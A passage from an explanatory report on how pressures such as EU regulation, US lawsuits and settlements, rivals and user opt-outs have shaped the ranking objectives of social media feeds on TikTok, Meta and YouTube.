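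The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September, leaves a similar gap. It would ban platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, a rule that officials told Martin was directly inspired by the TikTok investigation. A platform could comply with this wording by giving another value a weight of 0.01, which would leave nearly every feed as it was. In the earlier example of a score that mixes engagement with another value, the two posts did not change places until the other value had a weight of about 0.36.

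In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding, industry-wide design rules instead of quick fixes. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) notes that the findings matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Officials also acknowledged that the problem extends beyond TikTok.

The threat of a fine could still outweigh the revenue from a more engaging feed. In the earlier model of platform profits, halving the push for engagement cost 2.3% of the revenue from each user in the ranked feed. A company that made this change only in Europe, and earned a quarter of its revenue there, would lose about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue a year. A fine of 6% of annual worldwide revenue would equal roughly ten years of that loss. The DSA also allows daily penalties if a company defies a final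 decision.

The Commission has not yet imposed any of this. These findings are preliminary, and neither the TikTok nor the Meta case seems to have reached a final decision by early December 2026. The companies can inspect the evidence, contest it or offer commitments, and could later appeal to the EU's courts.

### American lawsuits

Lawsuits in the United States have brought faster changes, but mostly to parts of the platforms other than the ranking. The trial in the states' case against Meta began on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General, and the company settled about a week later without admitting liability. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, most of it over ten years. The higher figure is less than a third of the company's advertising revenue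 for one quarter.

Besides the feed option and the time limits, the settlement requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, but it does not change the ranking weights. Its terms on prompts are stricter than those for most opt-outs. Meta must offer the chronological feed within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and then every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect or favour either answer.

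TikTok accepted similar terms in Alabama in September. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that teenagers in the state will get the option of a non-personalised feed and a two-hour daily limit. Commission officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

Meta's settlement also shows how much the company worries about rivals. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all take on equivalent duties, the daily limit for teenagers on Meta's apps falls to one hour per app and two hours in total. About $5 billion of the payments depends on rivals accepting similar terms. A company that limits its own feed risks losing users' time to one that doesn't, so a rule for the whole industry is easier to accept than a change by one platform.

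The lawsuits have been more useful as a source of evidence. Chapman and Steinberg describe internal studies in which Meta and TikTok each appear to have classed millions of American minors' use as harmful or problematic. The companies' European risk assessments largely omit such data. TikTok's rule that new screen-time tools could cut use by no more than 5% is a launch metric, because it let managers reject a tool for reducing use too much.

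TikTok has also tested safety changes by withholding them from some users. Martin cites Bloomberg's account of an internal review, which found that the company had not given about 10% of its users a feature meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. Withholding a feature this way lets a company measure its long-term effects precisely, but it leaves some users without the protection.

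### Which pressures changed the objective

| Pressure | Clearest case | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling use or interaction | Facebook, 2018 | Launch metric and weights |
| Surveys | YouTube's valued watch time | A new prediction in the score |
| Internal research on harm | Facebook's angry emoji, 2018–2020 | One weight |
| Publicity | Instagram, 2022 | Amount of recommended content, for a time |
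| A growing rival | Instagram after 2022 | More recommended content |
| The owner's wishes | X, 2023 | Reach of one account |
| Advertisers | YouTube, 2017 | Rules on advertising |
| Litigation | Meta, 2026 | Options and limits for teenagers |
| Regulators | TikTok, 2026 | Nothing final yet |

Platforms made their most fundamental changes when managers decided that their measure of success was misleading. YouTube found that clicks did not measure what people valued, and Facebook worried that time spent did not reflect a decline in conversation. Both companies expected the new measure to serve the business in the long run. Outside pressure usually led to narrower changes, such as a rule about one type of content or a new setting.

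These causes are hard to separate. Facebook's 2018 change followed both a decline in comments and a year of criticism over false news and Russian interference in the American election. Companies have reason to present commercial decisions as concern for their users, and journalists who obtain internal documents tend to report the most damaging ones. For each change, the table gives the pressure with the best evidence, which may not be the one that mattered most.

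### Why the lack of evidence on opt-outs is weak

There is no documented case of a platform changing its ranking objective because of its opt-out rate. In the closest public example, Twitter instead treated its low opt-out rate in 2016 as support for the ranked timeline. In March 2022, Twitter put the ranked feed first for people who preferred the chronological one, then reversed this within days after they complained. The ranking stayed the same for everyone else.

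The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that opt-outs have had no influence, because companies do not regularly explain their decisions. Suppose that platforms made ten changes of objective, that opt-outs influenced one in five of them, and that the public learned the full reasons for one in five. Each change would have a 4% chance of producing a documented case, and the chance of finding none among all ten would be 0.96^10, or about 66%. The public record would therefore probably look as it does now even if opt-outs had influenced two of the changes.

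YouTube changed its metric in 2012 and Facebook in 2018, years before European law required an opt-out from profiling, which further weakens the evidence that opt-outs led to these changes. Opt-outs could still influence ranking decisions without anyone recording them as the cause. For example, a manager may reject a new ranking because it lowers total time on the app, without knowing that part of the drop came from people switching feeds.

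The internal documents from Facebook and TikTok name many measures, including sessions, comments, time spent and the use of safety tools. If opt-out rates had regularly decided which rankings the companies released, the documents would probably mention them. Their absence is modest evidence that opt-out rates have been unimportant so far, in a decade when few users opted out and the switches were awkward to use.

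Meta's settlement may provide a better test. The company will prompt American teenagers every 90 days to choose a feed, so it can compare their choices before and after each change to the ranking. If many more teenagers chose the chronological feed after a change, Meta would know within months. The public would find out only if Meta or the auditor released the figures, or if they came out in another lawsuit.
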